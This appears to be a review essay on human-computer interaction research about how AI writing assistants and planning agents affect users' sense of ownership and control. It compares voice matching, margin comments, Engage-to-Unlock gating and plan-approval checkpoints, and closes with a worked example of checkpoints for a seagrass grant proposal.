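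Another study, *From Use to Oversight*, offers some support for letting writers ask first. Most of its participants felt in control of their cover letters, partly, they said, because they could ask for suggestions whenever they wanted. Joshi and Vogel also cite a 2022 experiment by Lehmann and colleagues, in which writers felt more ownership when they inserted suggestions themselves than when the software inserted them automatically. But that experiment did not test whether it matters who asks for the suggestions. Unrequested help does not bother everyone. Of the 30 people who saw AI questions appear as they wrote their prompts, 24 appreciated them and four called them distracting or annoying.

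The evidence on suggestion length is better, because Dhillon and colleagues varied it and found that writers lost less of their sense of ownership with sentence suggestions than with paragraph suggestions. Short suggestions are therefore safer for ownership, though not necessarily for quality.

### A coach in name only

Calling the AI a coach could help if it led writers to treat suggestions as advice on their own work. The loss was slightly smaller for the cover letter, where Emma helped, than for the proposal, where the AI had no name. But the type of text changed along with the persona, and a letter about one's own career may feel more personal than a proposal for a software feature, whoever helps with it.

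Emma also did very little coaching, because the instructions told the model to continue the letter with exactly one sentence and give no explanation. Zhang and colleagues show that a persona does not prevent the loss of felt authorship when it keeps supplying text, but not whether it would help if the AI's behaviour changed as well.

### Marking the AI's words

A provenance cue visibly marks which words came from the AI. In Zhang and colleagues' editor, the AI's sentence was grey until the writer accepted it. This is meant to make accepting text a deliberate choice, so that the writer notices when a sentence doesn't say what she means. In *Ai.llude*, the AI's text stayed purple and anything the writer typed over it appeared in black.

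Neither experiment compared marked text with unmarked text, so the effect of marking on ownership is unknown and could even be negative. Zhang and colleagues propose a live meter showing what percentage of a draft came from the AI. This would help with attribution, since people remember poorly what an AI contributed. But an applicant who believed she had written most of her letter might see the meter reach 60 per cent and feel less like its author.

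Some writers might lower the meter's figure by rewriting the letter, which could make it more their own, while others might just swap in synonyms. A word count would also miss an argument that the writer took from the AI and rephrased. Marks and meters are a sensible remedy for confusion about who wrote what, but they may not restore felt authorship.

### Matching the writer's voice

Voice matching is the only one of the five patterns that Zhang and colleagues tested by giving a feature to one group and withholding it from another. Half the participants submitted a sample of their writing. GPT-4o described each sample's style in five points, and the editor added these to the instructions for each suggestion. Ownership was 0.43 points higher in this group than in the other, which made up for somewhat less than half of what people lost by using the AI.

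However, that figure averages over all three tasks, including the email, which everyone wrote without AI and where voice matching could have no effect. The estimated effect is 0.86 points for the cover letter and 0.34 for the proposal, and the latter could easily be due to chance. Ownership was lower for the cover letter than for the email, by 1.23 points without voice matching and 0.47 with it. An unfamiliar voice may jar most in a letter that presents the writer to a stranger.

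When the AI did not match a writer's voice, it produced stock phrases about leveraging their expertise and fitting the company's vision. When it matched the voice of a participant who had submitted a story about the joy of gardening, it compared a software tool to "breaths of fresh air revitalizing weary landscapes". That participant would probably have chosen a different voice for a technology company. People write differently for different readers, so a useful sample has to come from a similar kind of text.

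Expectation may also have affected the result, because only the group with voice matching gave a writing sample. People who know that an AI has studied their writing may recognize their own voice in whatever it produces. The postcard experiment by Draxler and colleagues compared real with pretended imitation, but it was too small to settle this. A better design would collect a sample from everyone and use it to match the voice of only half of them.

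### When personalisation backfired

Qin and colleagues found the opposite effect, which they call a personalisation paradox. Their 46 participants each read two opposing newspaper articles on a topic such as vaping or assisted suicide, highlighted what they considered important and wrote an argumentative essay. All of them could ask an AI for passages to use in the essay. The AI drew only on the participant's highlights in one group and on the full articles in the other.

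Personalisation lowered ownership from 4.80 to 3.72 on a seven-point scale, and autonomy, a score that mostly reflects a sense of control, from 5.38 to 4.39. People who used the personalised AI also gave themselves less credit, though they gave the AI no more. They accepted 49 per cent of the passages it generated, compared with 31 per cent in the group without personalisation, and made about a third as many edits. On average, unchanged AI text made up 92 per cent of their essays, compared with 71 per cent in the other group.

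People whose highlights guided the AI also marked more of the reading material (45 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the other group) and read for about three minutes longer. Qin and colleagues conclude that highlighting had become a way of "feeding the AI" rather than of understanding the articles. In support, they note that people in this group who highlighted more felt less ownership (a correlation of −0.45).

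This reading is plausible, but the researchers inferred the motive from logs and ratings and did not interview anyone about it. With 24 people in the group, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.7. The AI could also use only what participants had marked, so even a careful reader had good reason to highlight generously.

### Why the two results differ

The two teams used "personalised" to mean different things. Zhang and colleagues made suggestions sound more like the writer, while Qin and colleagues based suggestions on sentences that the writer had selected but journalists had written. Because the second tool did nothing to make the prose sound more like its user, that study gives no reason to doubt that a familiar voice can help.

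The amount of AI text probably matters just as much. In both experiments, personalisation led people to accept more of it. In Zhang and colleagues' editor, which offered a sentence at a time, personalisation raised the AI's share of the text by only a few points, from about 30 per cent. In the essay tool, which offered whole passages, it raised the share by 21 points, to almost the entire text. Personalised suggestions may increase a writer's sense of ownership over each sentence she accepts, but also lead her to accept more sentences. The net effect on ownership would then depend on how much AI text the tool lets her accept.

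The questionnaires may have widened the gap. Qin and colleagues asked people whether they were the text's author and main contributor, which is hard to agree with when AI wrote nine-tenths of the essay. Zhang and colleagues asked about personal and emotional connection, which a familiar voice could strengthen even if the writer had contributed less.

None of this explains for certain why the results conflict, because the experiments also differed in task, sample and AI model. An experiment with four groups could help. Half the writers would get suggestions matched to their own voice and half would not, and within each half, suggestions would be limited to one sentence for half the writers. Everyone would answer the same questions. If the amount of text explains the conflict, voice matching should help with single sentences and help less, or even do harm, with whole passages.

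The essay experiment also suggests that extra effort does not always create ownership. People whose highlights guided the AI spent longer reading but felt that the essay was less theirs. In Joshi and Vogel's study, people who wrote longer prompts also made an extra effort, but it went into characters and events they had invented. Effort may help mainly when it carries the writer's own ideas into the text, although the slider would be an exception if its effect is real.

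### Text that needs rewriting

An older approach was to make the AI's suggestions deliberately unusable without rewriting. *Ai.llude* tried this in 2024 with 27 creative writers. On request, its editor inserted either a fluent continuation of the story or a string of four unrelated fragments, such as a turn in the plot, a detail of the setting and a squirrel running across the grass. Writers who liked a fragment had to work it into the story themselves. An early version without punctuation or capital letters was too tiring to read.

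Writers kept less of the fragments than of the fluent text and used the fragments more for brainstorming, sometimes without keeping any of the words. The fragments therefore got people to rewrite, but that is not yet evidence that those people felt more like authors. Models in 2024 also produced plenty of flawed text without being designed to. Fluent prose is now the default, so a designer would have to withhold it on purpose, and users could get it from another chatbot in seconds.

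### Comments in place of text

A simpler way to stop an AI from taking over the wording is to have it comment in the margin of the writer's draft, as a colleague might. Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025), in *AnchoredAI*, built a Microsoft Word add-in that does this. The writer asks it to check the whole document for something, such as inconsistent verb tenses, and comments appear beside the relevant words.

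The model must quote the exact words that each comment refers to. The software looks for those words in the document and discards the comment if they aren't there. If the words occur more than once, the software widens the reference to the sentence and then to the paragraph until only one place matches. The full system also tracks later edits, so a writer who has changed a sentence can ask beneath the comment whether the new version is better.

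Lou and colleagues compared these comments with an AI chat window beside the document. Twenty-two university students used both, in random order, to revise four sample essays from an American college admissions test. With each tool, they had eight minutes to improve the wording of one essay and eight to improve the structure of another. The researchers switched off replies to comments so that the add-in would not become a second chat.

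| Measure | Chat | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paste, wording task | 199 | 35 |
| Words per paste, structure task | 186 | 69 |
| Share of the essay changed, wording task | 22.5% | 6.8% |
| "I am the main contributor to the content of this revision" | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Felt in control of the revision | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Should be named as the essay's reviewer | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 52 | 81 |
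| Effort (0–100) | 41 | 73 |

The three ratings of agreement had standard deviations of about 1, so the gain in feeling like the main contributor was very large and the gain in control was moderate. Students pasted about as often with both tools, but they pasted far less text each time with the comments. With the chat, some read through an entire revised essay and then copied it. One student preferred the comments because the AI "suggests what to do—it doesn't tell you what to write". Several compared the comments to feedback from a classmate.

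Park and colleagues could not establish that asking for feedback protects ownership, because writers chose what to ask for. In this study, the same students used both tools, so differences between people cannot explain the result.

The length of each comment, rather than its location, may have made the difference. The chat's answers averaged 302 words, while the add-in produced about 15 comments of 29 words each. A chat limited to short comments might have done nearly as well. If so, the applicant could get much of the benefit by telling an ordinary chatbot to comment on her letter and not rewrite it.

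The students were also revising essays they had not written, so they could feel ownership of the revision but had no voice or argument of their own to protect. Someone revising her own letter might gain more from comments, because she would keep her own sentences, or less, because she would be quicker to reject a chatbot's wholesale rewrite. On the structure task, students changed similar proportions of the essay with both tools.

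The students' sense of contribution came with more effort. Mental demand rose by 29 points out of 100, although frustration did not reliably change and the tasks took about the same time. Lou and colleagues consider this a "desirable difficulty", psychology's term for an obstacle that makes people process material more deeply. Some students agreed, saying that the comments had made them think. But calling the extra effort desirable would require evidence that it improved the essays or taught the students something. The researchers conclude that quality was comparable, yet their results include no quality ratings.

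Comments are still the most promising of these changes for someone who already has a draft, because they leave the wording to the writer and improved ratings of both ownership and control. They are less useful to someone starting from an empty page. The AI also chooses which passages need attention, so the *PeerPen* user who wanted to mark the weak sentences himself would have the same complaint about comments, even if he had written every word.

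## Checkpoints that make the user contribute, choose or approve

A checkpoint stops the AI from going further, or from offering some capability, until the user has contributed, chosen, edited or approved something. Without one, a writer who gets comments in the margin can ignore them all and ask the AI for a finished letter.

Designers put checkpoints at four points in the work. Going by the theory of psychological ownership, each should help in a different way.

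| Where the AI stops | What the user has to do | Route to ownership it could restore |
|---|---|---|
| Before it writes | Contribute an idea, argument or facts | Investment of self |
| Before it generates from its assumptions | Correct what the AI has filled in | Control over how the AI frames the task |
| Before it acts on a plan | Edit or approve the plan | Control over content and order |
| Between stages | Read one part before the next begins | Intimate knowledge |

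These pairings are predictions, and they don't account for the fact that a compulsory checkpoint is itself a way of managing the user. A checkpoint could therefore restore users' sense that the work is theirs but leave them feeling managed. The applicant who had to answer twelve questions in a fixed order met a checkpoint at every question, and she resented it.

### A chatbot that waits for the writer's argument

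Su and colleagues tested Engage-to-Unlock, a checkpoint that requires users to contribute, with 398 people who wrote at least 200 words about the four-day working week. Their chatbot had two modes. "Teach-me" helped writers develop and assess their own drafts but did not write for them, while "Tell-me" produced text on request. Tell-me opened only when an AI classifier found both a position and a supporting claim in the essay. A circular gauge showed progress, with one half for the position and the other for the supporting claim.

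The threshold was low enough that a writer might have passed it with one sentence, such as "Most firms should try a four-day week, because rested staff make fewer mistakes." Nine of the 107 people in this group still never passed it.

| Measure | No AI | Standard chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Time-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 98 | 107 | 94 |
| Share of the essay copied from the AI | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
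| Prompts sent | – | 3.35 | 7.70 | 5.40 |
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent on a later checking task | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

People who first had to contribute sent more than twice as many prompts as people with the standard chatbot, and they copied much less of the AI's text. They also reported more effort (5.15 against 4.47 out of 7). But they did not feel reliably more in control, and they were not reliably more willing to publish the essay under their own name, which is how the study measured ownership.

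The control rating leaned in the expected direction (p = 0.085 after correction). With about 100 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference, and the publishing question might not have detected a change in felt ownership. A small benefit is therefore still possible, but the result doesn't support a large one.

The 20-percentage-point drop in AI text may have made so little difference because the checkpoint mainly reduced the number of people who copied from the AI, and did much less to reduce how much the others copied. In the Engage-to-Unlock group, 47 per cent of essays contained a run of at least eight words from the AI, compared with 71 per cent in the standard group. If the remaining essays contained no AI text, the writers who did use it took about 58 per cent of their essays from the AI with the checkpoint and 66 per cent without it. Those who copied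 despite the checkpoint had contributed first but still ended up with mostly AI text, like the essay writers who received an AI draft of their own outline.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the requirement to contribute. When Tell-me unlocked, a banner announced it, but the chatbot stayed in Teach-me until the writer switched. Of the 98 people who unlocked Tell-me, only 46 sent it a prompt. A chatbot that started in Teach-me, with no lock, might have had a similar effect.

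### The contribution or the wait?

Writers who must earn access to a text generator also have to wait for it, and the wait alone could explain the results. Su and colleagues therefore added the time-matched group. Each person in it received Tell-me after the same number of minutes as an earlier participant in the Engage-to-Unlock group, regardless of what they had written. Of the 60 who received it before submitting, 38 had not yet stated a position and a claim, and 16 of those still had an empty page.

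The two groups copied similar amounts of AI text, spent about as long writing and reported similar effort. Those effects could therefore come from the delay, or from starting in Teach-me, which both groups did. But the people who had to contribute sent more prompts, and they were faster to finish the later task, in which everyone judged without help eight AI-written passages about the same sources.

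Two problems weaken this comparison. The researchers recruited the time-matched group later, without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. A software fault also stopped the timer at 20 minutes, and 14 people whose access was due after that never got it. Another 20 never got access because of the study's design, 12 because they submitted too early and eight because they were paired with someone who had never unlocked the feature. The fault probably lowered the amount of AI text in the time-matched group, so Engage-to-Unlock might have compared somewhat better if the timer had worked.

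### Separate help for each stage of writing

Su and colleagues took their questions about control, satisfaction and publishing from an earlier experiment that had a very different result. In *AI in the Writing Process*, Siddiqui, Feliciano and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 90 undergraduates to write an 800- to 1,000-word essay with no AI, with a chat assistant or with Script&Shift. Script&Shift is an editor in which writers build a text from movable layers and use a separate assistant for each job, such as brainstorming or feedback.

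| Agreement from 1 to 7 | No AI | Chat | Script&Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in control while writing | 5.83 | 3.34 | 6.59 |
| Content with the writing | 5.50 | 2.83 | 6.34 |
| Comfortable publishing it in own name | 4.90 | 3.21 | 5.90 |

Script&Shift even scored higher than writing alone, which AI tools rarely do on such questions. Its users' essays also contained more analysis than those of the other two groups, although overall essay scores overlapped heavily.

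The gap between the two AI tools is hard to believe, however. For control, Cohen's d is about 4, which would mean that almost nobody in the chat group felt as much in control as even the lowest-scoring Script&Shift users. Yet the chat users also agreed strongly that the essay kept their original voice (6.10) and that the AI had not replaced their writing (6.07), which seems unlikely if they felt so little control. The researchers had also built Script&Shift.

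The experiment is a reason to take seriously the idea of dividing help by stage, but it provides little evidence about compulsory stops. Writers decided when to call on each assistant, and that freedom may be what they liked.

### Correcting what the AI has assumed

When a prompt is short, the AI guesses the details that the user left out. The tool that Wang and Pushkarna tested shows those guesses in a "belief graph", a diagram of the things in the scene and the relations between them. If someone asks for a party with a cat and a bunny, the two animals have solid borders, and a patio that the AI added has a dashed one. The user can delete the patio, change the cat's breed or change who is hosting. The tool also asks clarifying questions, each with three to five answers to choose from and a "You Decide" button that leaves the choice to the AI.

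The eight participants rated the tool's effect on a scale where 3 meant no change. Agency averaged 4.09 and control 3.89, but ownership averaged only 3.22 and authorship 2.75. Four of the eight felt a good deal of ownership. The others included the participant who had lost track of what they wanted while picking options, and a designer who would have felt more ownership if they had started with their own idea. When working only in words, the same designer felt they were "yielding most creative styling choices to the model".

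All eight participants thought the clarifying questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools. They disagreed about the belief graph, and one designer found that its structure did not match how they were thinking. Participants compared the tools from memory, and there was no control group. Still, the results suggest that correcting assumptions helps more with the feeling of being managed than with the feeling that the work is not one's own.

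A second small study, *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026), tested an AI that interpreted what the user wanted to do to a picture, chose the relevant adjustments and set their starting values. Users could then change or remove any adjustment. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred this to the version without AI composition. As a group, participants felt significantly less in control with the AI version, though most did not feel less like the author.

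The paper explains this by separating control over execution from control over framing. A warmth slider lets the user decide how warm a photo should look, but someone else has already decided that warmth is what the photo needs. Similarly, a clarifying question with five good answers lets the user choose an answer but not the question. A checkpoint for assumptions should therefore let people reject the question and add something the AI didn't list.

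### Editing a plan before an agent acts

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching the web, running code or changing files, and do much of this without the user. Many agents now present a plan first. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which the user can edit the plan's steps, ask for a new plan or accept it. The agent starts only after the user accepts a plan, and must ask for approval again if it later needs a different one.

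A separate guard stops the agent before actions the user could not undo. The developers label each type of action in advance. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, another AI model judges whether approval is needed.

Early evaluations of such agents mostly tested whether they worked. *Magentic-UI* covers task performance, interaction quality, usability and resistance to attacks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) had 12 employees of a technology firm use the same system and recorded whether they completed tasks correctly and how usable they found it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) had 248 people supervise an agent that ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. It measured trust, confidence, plan quality, accuracy and workload, but not people's sense of control or ownership.

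*Plan-Then-Execute* shows that letting people edit an agent's plan can do harm. In a task that involved setting and changing alarms, the agent's plan was already perfect, and when people could edit it, the rate of correct execution fell from around 92 per cent to around 79. In a currency exchange task with a faulty plan, editing raised the rate, but only from zero to about 12 per cent. People who could edit also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

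*Cocoa* (2024) came closer to measuring control. It tested a research assistant that writes its plan into the user's document. The user can edit each step, run the steps one at a time and take on any of them personally. Sixteen researchers found it easier to steer than a chat assistant (a median rating of 4 out of 5, against 3), but no easier to use and no more useful. They left about two-thirds of the agent's proposed steps unchanged.

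Most participants also gave every step to the agent, partly because the session was short. Seven then used the system for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, often strategy, arguments and core ideas. One researcher often kept the last step, which was the main innovation, because nobody had done it before and the agent could not be trusted with it. Given time, people seem to put the checkpoints at the steps where they make their main contribution.

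*SHRIMP* (2026) found that people felt more control over a robot when they could step through and edit its plan than when they saw no plan. This comparison varies both whether people see the plan and whether they can edit it, so seeing the plan may explain part of the gain.

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a Microsoft Excel agent with 24 people. One version acted at once, while the other asked questions and proposed a plan of at most seven steps. People more often felt that the version without a plan was "steering me towards its own goals", one of the few questions in this research about being managed. But planning hardly changed whether they considered themselves creatively responsible for the spreadsheet, which 16 of the 24 did with the planning version and 14 did with the other. The finished spreadsheets were also similar. The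 researchers had demonstrated the planning features beforehand, which may have made the planning version look better.

*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) gives programmers a more elaborate checkpoint. Coding agents usually present a plan as one long message. Waypoint turns it into a document that marks the agent's assumptions, notes the evidence for each and lists the alternatives the agent rejected. The developer can comment on any passage and add tests that the finished code must pass. Sixteen developers planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. They felt more in control with Waypoint (4.13 against 3.25 out of 5) and more willing to let the agent go ahead. The questionnaire had no item on whether the plan felt like theirs.

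### When approval becomes a formality

Many people approve plans they have barely read. Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, mostly software professionals. Six skimmed plans, set themselves a time limit or approved them without scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". In the Excel study, 14 of the 24 participants changed nothing in the first plan they saw.

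A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because the plans may be good. Quick approval can also be sensible, as when one interviewee spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. The results for faulty plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* are stronger evidence of carelessness. Between 79 and 97 per cent of people who could only look at those plans trusted them, depending on the task and group.

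Approval can also make people feel in control without doing much else. Fourteen of the Excel users praised being able to edit or rearrange the plan, but only two edited it in the plan pane. Kumar and colleagues argue that such features are valuable even when nobody uses them, which may be true for users' comfort. Waypoint's users felt more in control than with the ordinary plan mode and were readier to authorise the work, but they did no better on a quiz about the code and their plan. The quiz had only three questions, so it could have missed an improvement.

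Approving a plan, even carefully, is not the same as authoring it. The person decides whether the plan goes ahead, but the AI has already determined what there is to approve. The survey respondent who was in the loop but not in charge was in this position. Architects and film directors also approve other people's work and feel like its authors, but they gave the brief before anyone drew or filmed anything, and they know the work well enough to send it back. Approval can complete a process that the person has already shaped, but it is unlikely to replace shaping it.

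Users made 83 separate requests with Waypoint, a fuller checkpoint, compared with 54 in the ordinary plan mode. They also asked more often for tests and for changes to what the software should do. One user wanted deleted items to stay recoverable for 30 days, with the days remaining shown, and the agent built this. Among the requests that researchers could check in the finished code, agents carried out 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 without it. Whether agents carry out requests matters for any checkpoint of this kind, because users have little control if the agent ignores the plan.

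Asking users to approve fewer things can make them less likely to approve without reading. Waypoint treats an assumption as accepted unless the developer rejects it, which avoids a long row of buttons but counts a lack of response as approval. The conceptual paper *Human-AI Collaboration* (Weiss, 2026) recommends that people who delegate work reclaim control by reviewing at least a sample of the output. Designers could also replace the "approve" button with a task that requires reading, such as choosing between two plans and giving a reason.

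### What a stop costs

Reviewing and revising a plan took 18 minutes on average with Waypoint and eight with the ordinary plan mode. Planning a spreadsheet added less than two minutes, and people made fewer corrections afterwards. Engage-to-Unlock lengthened writing by almost five minutes, or about a fifth, but its users then saved almost five minutes on the checking task. Su and colleagues conclude that the checkpoint moved effort to an earlier stage without adding to the total. That holds only if the later work draws on the same knowledge, as it may when a student has to defend her essay after submitting it.

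Being interrupted can bother users more than the time a checkpoint takes. Writers did not find Engage-to-Unlock more disruptive than the standard chatbot, perhaps because they could keep talking to it while Tell-me was locked. Several Excel users preferred the version without a plan because they could see results and change their minds as they went. So did people who put many requirements into their first message, who probably had less need of questions. In *SHRIMP*, users found the work more demanding when they could edit the robot's plan than when they could only view it, except on the two most complex tasks.

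Let *p* be the chance that the user would change something at a checkpoint, *c* the time it would take to fix the problem later, and *t* the time the checkpoint takes. As a rough rule, the checkpoint saves time if *p* × *c* is greater than *t*. Felt authorship is a separate reason to include a checkpoint, and it can justify one that doesn't save time.

### Checkpoints in a grant proposal

Suppose a marine ecologist has three weeks to apply for money to restore a seagrass bed, and an AI agent will plan and draft the proposal. All the details here are invented.

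The first stop comes before the agent outlines anything. She writes about 150 words on why earlier plantings failed and what she would do differently, and the tool copies them unchanged into the opening page. Investment of self matters most here because this is her main contribution. She writes more than Engage-to-Unlock required, because giving a position and a single claim there did not noticeably change how people felt. While she writes, the agent can read the funder's rules, so neither has to wait.

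Next, the agent lists the few assumptions that would change the project if wrong, separating what it found in documents from what it guessed. It has guessed that a boat is free in May and that a local diving club will help. She answers in her own words and adds that the harbour authority closes the bay in June, which the agent had not asked about. This checkpoint gives her control over how the project is framed.

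The agent then proposes two designs, one using seeds at six sites and the other using transplanted shoots at three. She has to choose one or describe a third, and explain why in a sentence. An "approve" button would be quicker, but she could press it without thinking about the design, which a reviewer may well question her about.

After drafting the methods, the agent stops again, because the budget, the timetable and the partners' letters all depend on them. If there is a one-in-four chance that she would change the methods, and a late change would take eight hours, the stop takes 30 minutes and saves two hours on average. Reading the methods closely also helps her answer for them.

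The AI does not stop to consult the user about the reference style or the layout of her CV. With a 5 per cent chance of a ten-minute repair, a stop there would save her 30 seconds on average, and several such stops would teach her to press Enter without reading. She can check a sample at the end instead.

The last checkpoints come before the agent emails the diving club and before it submits the proposal, neither of which she can undo. These checkpoints protect her from mistakes but do little for her sense of authorship, which by then depends on the earlier ones.

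Together these might take her an hour and a half. If she already has a three-page plan from last year, she should be able to paste it in and pass the first two stops at once, so that she doesn't have to answer questions she has already settled. If she can't tell a colleague the next morning why the study uses six sites, the design stop has become a formality and should require more from her.
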